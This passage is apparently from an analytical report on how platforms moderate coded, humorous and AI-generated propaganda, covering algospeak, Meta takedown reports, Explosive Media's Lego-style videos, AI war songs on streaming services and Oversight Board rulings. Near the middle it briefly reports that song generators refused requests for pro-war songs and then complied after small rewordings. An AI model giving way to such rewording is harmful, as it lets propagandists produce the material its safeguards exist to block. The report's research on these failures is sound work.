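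Words about killing were disguised more often than any other group, yet they appeared in plain form about 94% of the time. The true share is somewhat lower because Zhao counted only one kind of disguise, but creators evidently left many supposedly dangerous words undisguised.

Creators also disagreed with the commercial tools that some of them used to check scripts for risky words. In a sample of the captions, creators had disguised 171 words, but two such tools flagged only 61 of them (36%) between them. The tools also flagged thousands of words that creators had not disguised. Douyin says that it allows many commonly disguised words, and one of its vice-presidents dismissed some supposed bans as rumours.

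Zhao concludes that users' beliefs about moderation shape algospeak more than moderation itself does. That is plausible, but Zhao had no record of what Douyin removed or demoted, and the company's denials are no substitute for one. The sample came from YouTube, so it would also miss any video that a creator gave up on after trouble with Douyin.

Creators did seem to respond to one written rule, the ban in Chinese advertising law on absolute claims such as "the best". In videos with a sponsor's message, they disguised superlatives and similar words 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.2% in other videos the same channels posted on the same days. They disguised words about the police less often in the sponsored videos, so they were not just more careful about everything. But only 498 videos contained a sponsor's message, and Zhao could not explain the drop for other topics.

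### Whose speech the codes protect

Most people in the interview studies wanted to publish things they believed the rules allowed, but this doesn't mean that most coded speech is harmless. Klug and Yurechko's team excluded videos that showed extremism or graphic violence when they looked for people to interview, and someone who uses codes to harass others is unlikely to volunteer. In the British survey, half of the men who reported a removal said they had lost content some people might find offensive, so at least some removals may have been correct.

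The interviews show who could lose out if a filter learned the codes but still ignored context. Pase recounts in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that Evie Plumb, a sex educator, began disguising words after TikTok repeatedly flagged her videos, and later lost her account. Plumb worries that the disguised words will stop working too, and says they already make her videos harder for people with learning disabilities to follow. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle also disguises words on TikTok, mostly with symbols and numbers because euphemisms can confuse people outside a particular group. It can publish the same reporting in plain language on its own website, an option that many individual creators lack.

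## Takedown reports and investigations of coordinated campaigns

Platforms have removal records that creators lack, and they publish some of what they know after taking down a coordinated campaign. A takedown report may include where the accounts came from, what they posted and how many people followed them. It usually includes little about how style affected moderation, because a platform can remove a propaganda network's accounts for using false identities without running a classifier on its cartoons.

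### The networks Meta removed in 2026

Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, mostly covers investigations from the first half of the year. It describes nine influence operations in short case studies, as well as several campaigns linked to Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation. Meta removed all of them for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, so the decision did not depend on whether any post broke a rule.

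Every network in the report used generative AI in some way that Meta could identify. The simplest use was a profile photo of a person who doesn't exist. Some networks made videos of invented people talking to the camera, video advertisements, or stylised animation. Meta does not compare how long each form stayed online, so its report can't show whether animation helped networks avoid removal.

One Russian network attracted few followers despite its elaborate production. It invented a think tank, the "International Burke Institute", with its own index of national sovereignty and a staff of fictitious analysts and journalists. It used AI to make profile photos and videos of the same non-existent people. The network spent about $6,400 on advertising, but only about 200 accounts followed its Facebook Pages and about 200 followed its Instagram accounts.

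Meta says it identified the networks through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis, which operators find hard to mask completely even with AI. The case studies give examples of such signals. In a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria, different accounts posted identical stories within a very short time. In a Russian network aimed at Hungary, the operators renamed several dormant Pages simultaneously just before their campaign began. Both patterns would have looked the same if the accounts had been posting cartoons or songs.

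The networks differed widely in what they posted and how many followers they had:

| Network and main target | What it posted | Followers (approximate) | How Meta says it found the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, aimed at the United States | Political memes | 79,400 on Instagram | Internal investigation |
| Iran, aimed at Azerbaijan | News-style posts and videos with AI-generated characters | 23,600 on Facebook, 77,200 on Instagram | No specific account |
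| Israel, aimed at several countries | Posts from invented local brands, with AI-written comments | 32,500 on Facebook, 248,000 on Instagram | Investigation of suspected networks in the region |
| France and Spain, aimed at France and West and Central Africa | Patriotic advertisements, then political posts | 184,200 on Facebook, 5,400 on Instagram | No specific account |
| Russia, aimed at Hungary | Links to fabricated news sites | 15,200 on Facebook | Meta's own investigation |
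| Russia, aimed mainly at France | Fake research and AI-generated experts | 200 on Facebook, 200 on Instagram | Information from OpenAI |

Meta says where the search started for only four of its nine case studies, and in three of those it cites its own investigations. Such an investigation could have begun with a post that a classifier flagged. Content screening could therefore have helped somewhat, although the general statement about behavioural signals suggests that the decisive evidence came from elsewhere.

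The tip from OpenAI also shows another way to find a network. An AI company may see an operator asking for a fake biography or a batch of comments, whereas a social media platform sees only the finished posts. OpenAI had already reported in 2024 that propagandists from Russia, China, Iran and Israel were using its products, according to Israelinfo's *ИИ в российских руках наводнил мир «военно-патриотическим» музыкальным хламом*.

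### Memes that broke no content rule

The Iranian network aimed at the United States is a less clear example of propaganda hidden in a humorous form than it may seem. Its 31 Instagram accounts included meme pages, and it shared anti-Republican memes, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). Americans are free to post such memes on Instagram, so a classifier that passed them would probably have been right. Meta objected to the people behind the accounts, who were posing as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities.

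The case is therefore not evasion by style. The meme format was probably meant to give the accounts content that real users might want to follow and share, and to make them resemble thousands of other political meme pages. The operators also tagged real journalists and politicians, hoping they would collaborate on posts.

The network run from France and Spain came closer to avoiding a rule about content. Meta says the network ran patriotic advertisements with no political subject to try to avoid the policies on political advertising. Once these had attracted followers, the operators showed those followers political posts that they did not pay to promote. They spent about $21,400 on advertising, or roughly 12 cents per Facebook follower if the advertisements brought in all of them.

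Even here, the operators posted two different messages, one to gather an audience and another to influence it, rather than restyling a political message as a patriotic one. A classifier that allowed the patriotic advertisement would have classified its content correctly. To catch the tactic, the platform would have to examine the Page's activity over several weeks.

### Doppelganger's "memes to nowhere"

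Doppelganger is the most persistent covert Russian operation that Meta tracks. Meta first reported it in 2022 and attributed it to the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company. By late 2024 the operation was producing large numbers of crude advertisements, each with a few words over an image. Meta calls the advertisements "memes to nowhere" because they did not link to outside websites and the operators did not try to build a following.

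Putting the words in an image and leaving out links could have helped the advertisements get past some filters. Software must extract the words from an image before a text classifier can process them, and a link scanner has no web address to check. But Meta says its automated systems quickly detect and block the advertisements, typically before anyone sees them. It has based this detection on the operators' behaviour and added defences designed specifically for the campaign.

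If that is right, putting the text in an image gave Doppelganger little protection. However, Meta doesn't say how many advertisements the operation submitted or what share got through. If it submitted 100,000 and Meta blocked 99%, a thousand would still have run. Meta also doesn't say how its systems would have treated the same words as plain text, so readers can't estimate the effect of the format from the report.

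A content classifier would in any case have found little in the advertisements to flag. One of them complains, in machine translation, that stupid and greedy rulers are depriving millions of people of a future. An ordinary voter could post the same complaint, so a classifier strict enough to remove it would also remove a great deal of normal political speech.

Doppelganger stopped abruptly in late January 2026 and returned in March, targeting Hungary before its election. In late May it resumed targeting France and Germany, but not Israel. Meanwhile, organisations linked to it started several smaller campaigns that used different methods. Meta attributes this change to years of defensive pressure. That is plausible, though the operators may also have been adapting to particular elections and audiences.

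Some of the newer campaigns promoted genuine news articles, which needed no disguise. A network aimed at Armenia's parliamentary election boosted articles that suited its purposes. Another promoted Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president, while running surveys to measure whether Americans viewed him favourably. No classifier could find a violation in the text of a genuine Reuters article, because the deception lay in who was paying to promote it.

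### Where content screening still matters

The same report shows that behavioural detection is less dominant in other areas. Meta says it acts against terrorist organisations mostly through routine content enforcement. Software that interprets images has also helped its investigators identify violating content about ten times faster. The rules on terrorism do concern the message, so propaganda in an unfamiliar style could stay up longer than propaganda that resembles earlier examples. Meta doesn't report how often this happens.

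Meta acted against more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated posts to find targets for gift-card scams, and it says such posts look just like ordinary ones. It also found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that an operation in Pakistan had mass-produced, probably for later use. The dormant accounts had no posts for a classifier to examine.

### Explosive Media and the Lego-style videos

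Explosive Media is a Tehran-based outlet that became famous in 2026 for pro-Iranian videos with AI-generated Lego-like figures. The fullest account of it is *Explosive Media* by RRM Canada, the Canadian government unit that monitors foreign information operations. The outlet started on Telegram and Instagram on 25 June 2025 with one-minute Farsi videos about that month's twelve-day war. These videos had human hosts, and few people watched them.

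On 7 March 2026, a week after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Explosive Media switched to English videos with Lego-style figures. One showed President Trump having a nightmare about the consequences of bombing Iranian civilian infrastructure and ended with him in tears eating a taco, a reference to the taunt "Trump Always Chickens Out". The National describes a more gradual change, with the videos beginning to look more polished as tension rose in February. Their audience grew quickly, especially on TikTok.

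RRM Canada estimates that at least 83 million users watched the videos in March, but its report also refers to "83 million total views". One person can watch several videos, so if the figure counts views and the average viewer watched three, only about 28 million people saw them. RRM Canada adds that the true number was probably higher because platforms frequently removed the videos, and concludes that 200 million users likely watched at least one.

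The report doesn't explain how it got from 83 million to 200 million. If the whole difference came from videos that platforms had removed, those videos would account for 117 million of the 200 million, or nearly 60%. In that case, platforms must have removed many of them after they had spread widely. But the difference could also include copies on other accounts, so it can't be used to measure how slowly the platforms acted.

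### State ties and the removal from YouTube

Explosive Media denies any link to the Iranian state. It presents itself as an independent outlet funded by cryptocurrency donations from its audience. In a BBC interview on 11 April, a representative acknowledged that the Iranian government was a "customer" but denied that it employed the group, according to The Jerusalem Post. The representative said the team had fewer than ten people and chose Lego-style graphics "because it is a world language".

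RRM Canada assesses that the outlet is likely linked to Saeed Jalili, who represents Iran's Supreme Leader on the Supreme National Security Council. Its main evidence is that a man who hosted more than 20 of the Farsi videos strongly resembles someone who worked on Jalili's social media team during the 2024 presidential election. Instagram listed this team member as a collaborator on one of the Lego-style videos. In June 2025 the same team member appeared on Jalili's Telegram account and directed its followers to Explosive Media.

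This is good evidence of a personal and political connection, but weaker evidence that the state commissioned or controlled the videos. The report's wording varies between a direct link to the state and a likely link to Jalili. PressTV's *Iranian animation studio explosive media featured in World's 500 Most Influential Muslims* (2026) shows Iran's state broadcaster celebrating the group in December, but the state could have praised the videos without ordering them.

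YouTube first suspended the channel on 27 March, according to an AFP report in The Jerusalem Post. By 10 April the channel was gone again. *Iran-linked AI Lego video account removed by YouTube*, by Combs, reports that the group posted on X that YouTube had taken the channel down for "violent content" and asked whether Lego-style animations were really violent. YouTube gave a different reason the following week, saying it had terminated the channel for violating its policies on spam, deceptive practices and scams.

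If YouTube removed the channel for violence, its software or a reviewer recognised violence in scenes acted out by toys. If it removed the channel for spam or deception, the videos' visual style may have been irrelevant. YouTube's statement is better evidence of the official reason, but it is vague. The National points out that the policies in question cover things as varied as misleading thumbnails, comment spam and unauthorised use of other people's material.

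The Lego look may have made removal more likely. A familiar toy brand attracts viewers, but it could also give a platform or the brand's owner grounds to object, which an ordinary cartoon would not. There is no evidence that this happened. Lego had not responded to The National's questions, and YouTube did not mention copyright.

After the group lost its YouTube channel, its accounts on X, TikTok, Telegram and other platforms were still running in mid-April. Instagram had blocked the group's account for several hours the week before and then restored it. The Jerusalem Post relayed reports that Instagram had removed the group, but the next day The National listed that account as still running. A termination on one platform is therefore weak evidence of whether the same videos broke the rules elsewhere.

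### What the Explosive Media case proves

The case is strong evidence that a change of presentation can accompany a huge increase in audience, but much weaker evidence that the toy style caused the increase, because almost everything else changed at about the same time.

| | Before the switch | From 7 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main language | Farsi | English, with Farsi continuing on Telegram |
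| On screen | Human hosts | Lego-style AI figures, with some human hosts in Farsi |
| Intended audience | Farsi speakers | People around the world |
| Platforms | Telegram and Instagram | Also TikTok, Threads, Bluesky, Spotify and others |
| Subject at launch | The twelve-day war of June 2025 | The new war with the United States and Israel |
| Promotion | Jalili's Telegram account | State media accounts on X and worldwide news coverage |

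English alone would have made a much larger audience available. State media probably helped the first video spread early, since RRM Canada found Russian and Iranian state-controlled accounts promoting it on X within 12 hours. They seem to have mattered less afterwards. Accounts located in Russia or Iran produced only about 4 million of the 83 million views in March, which suggests most of the spread came from people elsewhere.

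The best available explanations concern the videos' audience rather than moderation filters. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which RRM Canada cites, credits humour and an appeal to people who would not normally engage with material about war. The technology publication 404 Media points to the worldwide familiarity of Lego. Jessica Brandt, who directed the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center from 2023 to 2025, also considers the videos effective at reaching people. Gateway Journalism Review quotes her describing them as trolling rather than disinformation or traditional war propaganda.

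That description matters for moderation because platforms generally allow people to ridicule a president. But the videos also made false claims, including, according to The Jerusalem Post, that Iran had captured the pilot of a downed American jet. A platform might allow the ridicule, label or remove the false claim, and ban the account for hiding who ran it. If a video stayed up, the rules may simply have allowed it.

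The frequent removals of Explosive Media's videos also count against the idea that the toy look kept them safe. The removals show that platforms could identify many of the videos as violations, but not how quickly, or whether software, users or reviewers found them. A classifier may have scored some of the videos too low because it associated toys with children's entertainment, as may have happened with the disturbing cartoons on YouTube. But no platform has published scores for them, and nobody has compared the videos with live-action versions of the same scripts.

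Explosive Media's Telegram channel still carries Farsi videos in both human-hosted and Lego styles, so a researcher could partly separate the causes by comparing views for videos of each style published in the same week. Because the language and platform would be the same, the comparison would help show whether the style attracts viewers. Testing how the style affects moderation would require uploading matched videos to a platform that screens them, or access to the platform's scores.

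Other producers clearly think the style works, since RRM Canada has found a growing number of imitators. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, estimates that Iran's wider AI campaigns, which also borrowed from Minecraft and Pixar-style animation, drew more than a billion views in the first month of the war. Like the lower figure for Explosive Media, this is a count of views rather than people.

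### AI-made war songs on streaming services

Songs present a different problem because a streaming service may contain thousands of separate uploads with no obvious network behind them. On 2 October 2026, Steven Lee Myers reported in The New York Times that AI-made songs carrying Russian war propaganda had spread across the main streaming services. The Ukrainian non-profit Terrecon had catalogued 981 of them, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's summary of the story, *Россия заваливает стриминги ИИ-песнями с антиукраинской пропагандой и прославлением войны*.

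The songs range from sentimental ballads to thrash metal and appeared on services including Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube and Deezer. Most date from after 2024, when the song generators Suno and Udio became popular. Many justify the 2022 invasion or insult Ukrainians. One of the best known, a rock ode to Russian artillery, gained more than 2 million views on YouTube in two years.

The Russian state's role is unclear, as the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026) notes in its account of the same story. The artillery song came from an individual user in Siberia. A representative of a Moscow institute that promotes internet content has said that the institute supported more than 350 artistic projects about the war, but this doesn't connect it to the 981 songs. Some of the songs' creators may work for the government, and others may support the war or want the income.

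24 Канал says that streaming services' algorithms react to individual banned words and not to the overall meaning of a song or a call for violence. If so, a song could praise an attack without triggering them. The claim is consistent with experiments in which text classifiers often relied on particular words, and with the difficulty software has transcribing singing. But the article cites no test of a streaming service's filter, and doesn't report which songs a filter examined, what score it gave them, or whether it would have flagged the printed lyrics.

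Researchers tested several song generators by asking them for pro-war songs in Russian and English. Some refused at first but produced similar songs after small changes to the requests, according to Andhrajyothy. This suggests a weakness in the generators' safeguards, not in the filters of services that distribute songs. The summaries don't give the number of requests or refusals, so they don't show how often the safeguards failed.

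Many of the songs might also be allowed under the services' rules. Praising Russian guns might break no rule, though a song that dehumanises Ukrainians could break one against hate speech. The 981 songs are those that Terrecon considered war propaganda, whether or not they violated a service's policy. Estimating how many violations the services missed would require judging each song against each service's rules and finding out whether the service had screened it.

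### Labels for AI music

Spotify's response was based more on how the songs were made than on their content. In September 2026 it began labelling AI-generated music and stopped recommending it, according to 24 Канал. A month later AiF's *Spotify убрал свыше 50 млн низкокачественных ИИ-треков из рекомендаций* (2026) reported that the service had excluded more than 50 million tracks from recommendations as low-quality AI content or spam.

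Removing AI-made songs from recommendations can reduce their audience without anyone having to interpret the lyrics. This still works when the genre changes, since a pro-war ballad and a pro-war metal song would both lose recommendations if the service recognised them as AI-made. It also affects harmless AI music and misses the same lyrics performed by a human band. People can still find a labelled song by searching or following a link.

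The policy also depends on recognising AI music. Lee (2026), in *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows*, reports that well-known AI artists went unlabelled on Deezer, Tidal, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube. Services that miss popular artists whom journalists have already identified may well miss an obscure war song too. That would be a failure to detect how the song was made, and would not show that melody or poetic language had hidden its message.

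Services might prefer such a broad measure to judging the lyrics because even an accurate classifier could be wrong about most of the songs it flags. Suppose that all 981 songs were among Spotify's 50 million excluded tracks, and that a lyrics classifier caught every one of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the rest. That would produce about 50,000 false positives, so about 98 of every 100 flagged songs would be mistakes. The real overlap between the two groups is unknown.

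### The campaigns nobody caught

A takedown report describes only the campaigns that somebody caught, so its counts alone don't show how well a format evades detection. If 20 networks post plain text, 20 post cartoons, and the platform catches half of each, its report will describe ten of each kind. If there are instead 100 cartoon networks and the platform catches only one in ten of them, the report will still describe ten of each kind, although cartoons now protect a network much better.

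For the same reason, Meta's finding that every network used AI doesn't show that AI made the networks easier or harder to catch. Meta also can't establish that behavioural detection remains effective by examining only the networks it found, since any network that hid its behaviour well enough would be missing from the sample. The report does establish that AI-generated content was not enough to protect these operations.

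Outside investigators sometimes find content that a platform's own systems have left up. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) identified a coordinated network that used artificial presenters, AI-written scripts and invented headlines about the war in Ukraine. One channel falsely reported that the port of Mykolaiv had been completely destroyed. The network, which apparently wanted to profit from interest in the war, drew nearly two billion views with videos that imitated ordinary news rather than using cartoons or songs.

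Comparing independent lists could give a rough idea of how many networks remain hidden. If a platform finds $n_1$ networks, outside researchers find $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

For example, if the platform finds 20, the researchers find 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures.

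Estimating the number of undetected networks from the overlap between two lists assumes that the two searches are independent, but investigations of influence operations usually are not. Companies exchange tips, as OpenAI and Meta did, and networks that one investigator finds easily are likely to be easy for another to find. Both problems increase the overlap, which would make the estimate too low. An estimate for cartoons or songs would also need separate lists for each style, with enough networks appearing on both lists to give a stable result.

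News coverage has the opposite bias from takedown reports, which cover operations that a platform stopped. Journalists wrote about Explosive Media because millions of people had watched its videos. They would not have covered a toy-style video that a classifier blocked during upload or that nobody shared. The number of such failures is unknown, so the group's success doesn't show how often the style works.

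## Appeal rulings and outside audits: cartoons and memes left up or wrongly removed

Takedown reports seldom show how software or reviewers judged a particular cartoon, but appeal rulings sometimes do. Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals from users who believe the company wrongly removed a post or left one up. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on the post but not its wider recommendations. For a full decision, the Board asks Meta how it handled the post and publishes many of the answers. It also issues summary decisions when Meta admits a mistake after the Board raises a case.

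The Oversight Board chooses which appeals to take, often because a case points to a wider problem, so its rulings can't show how often Meta misjudges cartoons or jokes. But a ruling can show whether a classifier missed a particular post, the rules allowed it, a reviewer approved it, or nobody reviewed it.

### The Knin cartoon

In early December 2021, a Croatian Facebook page with more than 50,000 followers posted a two-minute video adapted from Disney's *The Pied Piper*. According to the Oversight Board's 2022 *Knin cartoon* decision, neither the caption nor the video named Serbs, but the editors had renamed the town Knin, after a city that Croatian forces retook from ethnic Serbs in 1995, reportedly killing or driving out Serb civilians. The piper came from a village known for its link to an anti-Serb war song. He herded the rats into a tractor, the kind of vehicle some Serbs had fled in,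 and the townspeople lived happily ever after.

The video drew over 380,000 views and 397 reports, 362 of them for hate speech. Meta's Croatian-speaking reviewers assessed it about 40 times, found no violation, and never passed it to the company's specialist teams. After several of these decisions, an automatic system began rejecting new reports so staff would not keep reviewing the same post. The video stayed up for about seven weeks. Meta removed it in late January 2022, after the Board had selected the case for full review.

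The reviewers probably had a shared reason for missing the violation in all 40 reviews. If each review had an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all 40 would miss it is $0.9^{40}$, or about 1.5%. The Board suspects that Meta's instructions led to the mistakes. Meta told reviewers to apply the letter of the policy and not to judge intent, and they seem to have concluded that a violation required an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats.

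They may therefore have understood the cartoon, as ordinary viewers did, judging by their comments. Even Meta's policy team first decided that the video broke the spirit of the hate-speech rule but not its letter. Meta changed its position only while drafting its explanation for the Board.

The Board held that the rule as written already covered the video. The rule banned dehumanising comparisons in written or visual form and did not require the attacker to name the group. The town, the village, the tractor and the music together made the target unmistakable. Some of these clues would have misled anyone who considered them separately. For example, the rats sing a song that honours a Serbian leader from the Second World War, so a transcript of the lyrics alone would look like Serbian nationalism, not an attack on Serbs.

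The Board asked Meta to tell reviewers that an implicit reference counts when people would reasonably understand it. The Board also found a veiled threat in the video, but Meta argued that a veiled threat would require a more overt link to the violent expulsion of Serbs.

The decision gives no classifier score, so it isn't evidence that the cartoon form fooled the software. A better classifier might have made little difference if it had only sent the video to reviewers following the same instructions.

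### A cartoon character and Holocaust denial

The meme in the Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024) was much less subtle. It showed Squidward, from the children's series *SpongeBob SquarePants*, presenting false claims about the Holocaust as fun facts. The claims were in plain English in a speech bubble, so software that extracted the text would have captured most of the message.

An Instagram user posted the meme on 8 September 2020, about a month before Meta explicitly banned Holocaust denial. Other users reported it four times before the ban and twice afterwards. Software handled four of the six reports, either judging the post acceptable or closing the report under rules meant to reduce reviewers' workload during the COVID-19 pandemic. Human reviewers examined the post and left it up on 7 October 2020 and again on 25 May 2023. The pandemic rules were still in force in May 2023,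 and Meta's software used them to close an appeal against the second decision. The post stayed up until the Board took the case in 2023 and Meta conceded that the post broke its rules, according to The Times of Israel's *Meta failing to catch Holocaust denial memes and innuendo, oversight panel concludes*.

The first reviewer may not have made a mistake, since Meta says its rules did not ban Holocaust denial at the time. The Board disagrees. The rules already banned mocking the victims of hate crimes, and the Board considered denial in the form of a cartoon meme inherently mocking. If the Board is right, the cartoon form made the violation clearer. By the time of the second review the ban was explicit, and Meta accepts that the reviewer was wrong. The reason for that error is unknown because Meta did not require reviewers to record why they left a post up.

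The user who posted the meme told the Board that it was a parody of the far right. The Board rejected this defence because the meme repeated standard denial claims without the exaggeration typical of satire. The user had also insisted in the comments that the claims were "real history".

Researchers working for the Board then searched Meta's platforms for other Holocaust denial. They found that some well-known denial terms had become much rarer since October 2020, but that denial survived in altered spellings, memes and cartoons. They also reported that people often borrow children's characters to get past moderation and reach a younger audience. That is plausible, but the same pattern could arise if the cartoons were just as common before the ban and Meta had become better at removing the terms. The researchers could search only public posts, so they couldn't count cartoons that Meta had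 already removed. Meta had no figures either, because its reviewers labelled such posts as hate speech without noting that they concerned the Holocaust.

Some shorter Oversight Board rulings concern even plainer violations. *Hateful memes video montage* (2024) concerns a three-minute video, with German music, whose memes included slurs and calls for violence. Meta left it up until the Board raised the case. Meta made the same mistake with a drawing that insinuated that Jews control the media, the subject of *Media conspiracy cartoon* (2024). *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* concerns a picture from November 2025 with a caption that openly blamed Jews for all the evil in the world. A classifier could have found the violation in the caption without interpreting the picture, so the visual style can't fully explain why the post stayed up.

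### Two emoji posts

The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) has much more detail on what the classifiers did. It covers two posts from May 2025 that used monkey emojis to insult Black people. One was a film clip that a Brazilian user turned into a joke about football clubs competing for young players, with the emoji as its caption. The other was a comment on an Irish video that condemned racism. Users reported the clip 12 times and the comment 62 times.

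Meta's automated systems flagged both posts as possible violations but took no action. In the Brazilian case, the classifier missed a restyled insult, rating the post acceptable. In the Irish case, it could not confidently identify the comment's language as English. The repeated emojis may have made the language harder to identify, but the Board doesn't establish this. It also doesn't report classifier scores for either post or a result for the same insult written in words.

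Human reviewers then made the same mistake as the software and left both posts up on appeal. Meta removed them only in July 2025, after the Board had selected the cases. Meta blamed ambiguous context, incomplete review, misapplied guidance and problems with language and tools. It had initially sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese. Meta's public policy specifically bans comparing Black people to apes, and its internal guidance listed the monkey emoji as a possible way of doing so, which makes unclear rules a poor explanation for the mistake.

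Applying the rule still required context. The Board examined 150 of the most popular public posts containing the emoji and found that most were about actual monkeys, memes or pranks. Among posts that discussed Black people, some used it as an insult, some condemned racism, and some seemed to come from Black users joking about themselves. A filter that blocked the emoji would therefore remove many harmless posts.

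Meta had also chosen to tolerate some missed violations. It told the Board that, to avoid wrongful removals, its classifiers prioritise explicit violations. In January 2025 it announced that, outside exceptional situations, it would stop removing hateful posts on automated detection alone and would instead act on reports from users and partner organisations. A coded insult can therefore stay up because of where Meta sets its threshold, even if a classifier could have recognised it.

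Meta told the Board that it now uses large language models more widely as a second opinion, mainly on posts already flagged for removal. At that stage, a model could prevent the removal of a wrongly flagged joke but could not catch an insult that was never flagged. No language model reviewed either of the emoji posts.

Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025), last updated in April 2026, includes the company's reply to the ruling. Meta says its newer AI systems will work alongside the classifiers and human reviewers for now. It also says it generally updates the classifiers' training data every day and continuously monitors their precision. However, monitoring precision doesn't show how many coded insults get through.

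Meta also says that its classifiers learn from thousands of human decisions, so they can reproduce reviewers' mistakes. If the 40 approvals of the Knin cartoon had entered the training data, they would have trained a classifier to allow such allusions. When reviewers and software both pass a coded attack, the cause is at least partly missing context or a badly explained policy, and a more capable classifier trained on the same decisions won't fix the problem.

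### Satire removed by mistake

A cartoon can also make a permitted message look like a violation. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Colombian user posted a mock version of the national police crest in which three officers beat a person lying on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later because it matched an entry in an image bank for criminal organisations, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). A reviewer had added the drawing to the bank by mistake, although Meta's procedure for such banks requires two reviewers to agree.

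The matching software correctly recognised copies of the drawing but repeated the original mistake on each one. Of the 215 people who appealed, 210 won. The user whose case reached the Board was apparently one of the other five, since Meta rejected that appeal and cited a different rule. So reviewers could disagree about the same drawing, though most got it right.

Each successful appeal restored one post but left the image in the bank, where it could trigger more removals. The unusual number of successful appeals alerted Meta's engineers, but the image was still in the bank a month later. Meta told the Board how many copies it had removed but did not let the Board publish the number. The company later began testing a tool that uses appeals to find patterns of false positives, according to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*.

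In the Oversight Board's 2021 *"Two buttons" meme* decision, the mistake was taking a joke literally. The original meme shows a sweating cartoon figure who can't choose between two buttons. A user had replaced the figure's face with a Turkish flag and labelled the buttons with the claims that the Armenian genocide was a lie and that the Armenians deserved it. The joke depends on the contradiction between these claims.

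Two moderators found a violation but cited different rules, and Facebook removed the meme on the day the user posted it. Facebook later argued that the sweating figure could be either condemning or embracing the claims. Most Board members disagreed, because people commonly use this format to point out contradictions and the flag made it clear whom the user was criticising. A minority thought the user's intent was still too unclear. The Board was not unanimous even with time to study the meme and its background, so there may be no agreed right answer against which to judge a classifier's decision on a similar joke.

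Facebook had an exception for satire at the time, but not in its public rules. It covered irony, exaggeration, mockery or absurdity that aims to expose or criticise something. Facebook had already dropped a broader exception for humour because it could not define what was funny in a way that moderators could apply at scale. Meta later added the satire exception to the public rules on the Board's recommendation. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* describes another change that followed the case, which lets users explain their posts when they appeal.

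Meta kept making similar mistakes. In August 2023 a Dutch cartoonist posted a drawing that attacked the Taliban's oppression of women, and Meta removed it under its policy on dangerous organisations. It restored the drawing after the Oversight Board raised the case. The Board's *Elon Musk Satire* (2024) concerns the same policy, this time applied to a made-up thread that showed Musk reacting to an offensive post. Satirists usually have to depict what they attack, so moderators or classifiers that respond to the subject without recognising the criticism will tend to remove such posts.

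Platforms can also remove political caricature under their bullying rules. In the case *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024), Meta had removed a picture of prominent politicians that the Oversight Board considered commonplace and instantly recognisable as satire. The Board warned that such removals could make it harder to criticise candidates during an election.

### AI-made videos that the rules allowed

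Some recent AI-made videos stayed up because Meta decided they did not break its rules. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) describes an altered news interview in which a volunteer for a women's health campaign appeared to give fitness advice while eating junk food. Meta has a rule against unwanted manipulated images of private individuals but concluded that it did not cover invented behaviour, so a classifier that did not flag the video would have been applying Meta's policy correctly.

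The Board overturned that decision in September 2026. The Board also ordered Meta to remove the video in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* for hate speech against refugees. Constantin (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that the Board made nine recommendations with the two rulings.

Humour affected how Meta treated an eight-second AI-generated video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar raging about automated campaign calls. According to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026), the company left it up without an AI label partly because it seemed to be a joke and so was unlikely to deceive many people about anything important. Meta based this decision on what its policy required, not on a low classifier score. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted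 Before Hungarian Election*, the Board took the case but dropped it in May 2026 after the user deleted the video, so it never ruled on whether Meta was right.

### CyberWell's audit of AI-generated antisemitism

Outside auditors can examine many more posts than the Board, but they usually can't see who or what reviewed them. CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026) tracks 307 AI-generated posts from January 2025 to February 2026, almost all of them from June 2025 on. The posts had drawn more than 30 million views. CyberWell, a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, had itself confirmed that every post was antisemitic. Platforms had removed 63.5% of them. The post counts in this table are calculated from CyberWell's published percentages.

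| Platform | Posts | Removed | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 110 | 97 | 88.2% |
| Meta's platforms | 115 | 77 | 67% |
| YouTube | 57 | 16 | 28.1% |
| X | 25 | 5 | 20% |

The figure for X depends on only 25 posts. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 39%. The gap between TikTok and YouTube is too large to attribute to sampling error, but the two platforms may have had different kinds of posts. CyberWell suggests that TikTok and Meta removed more because their rules deal more explicitly with AI-generated content. It also warns that posts openly glorifying or inciting violence often gained hundreds of thousands or millions of views before a platform removed them.

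The posts that stayed up were typically implicit, using coded language, mockery, stereotypes or a disclaimer that the post was satire. This fits the idea that changing a message's form protects it from removal, but the explicit posts differed in other ways too. CyberWell found an unusually large amount of violent content in the collection, and platforms tend to enforce rules on violence more strictly than rules on other hate speech. A mocking cartoon may have stayed up because it was less severe than an open call for violence, not because of its style.

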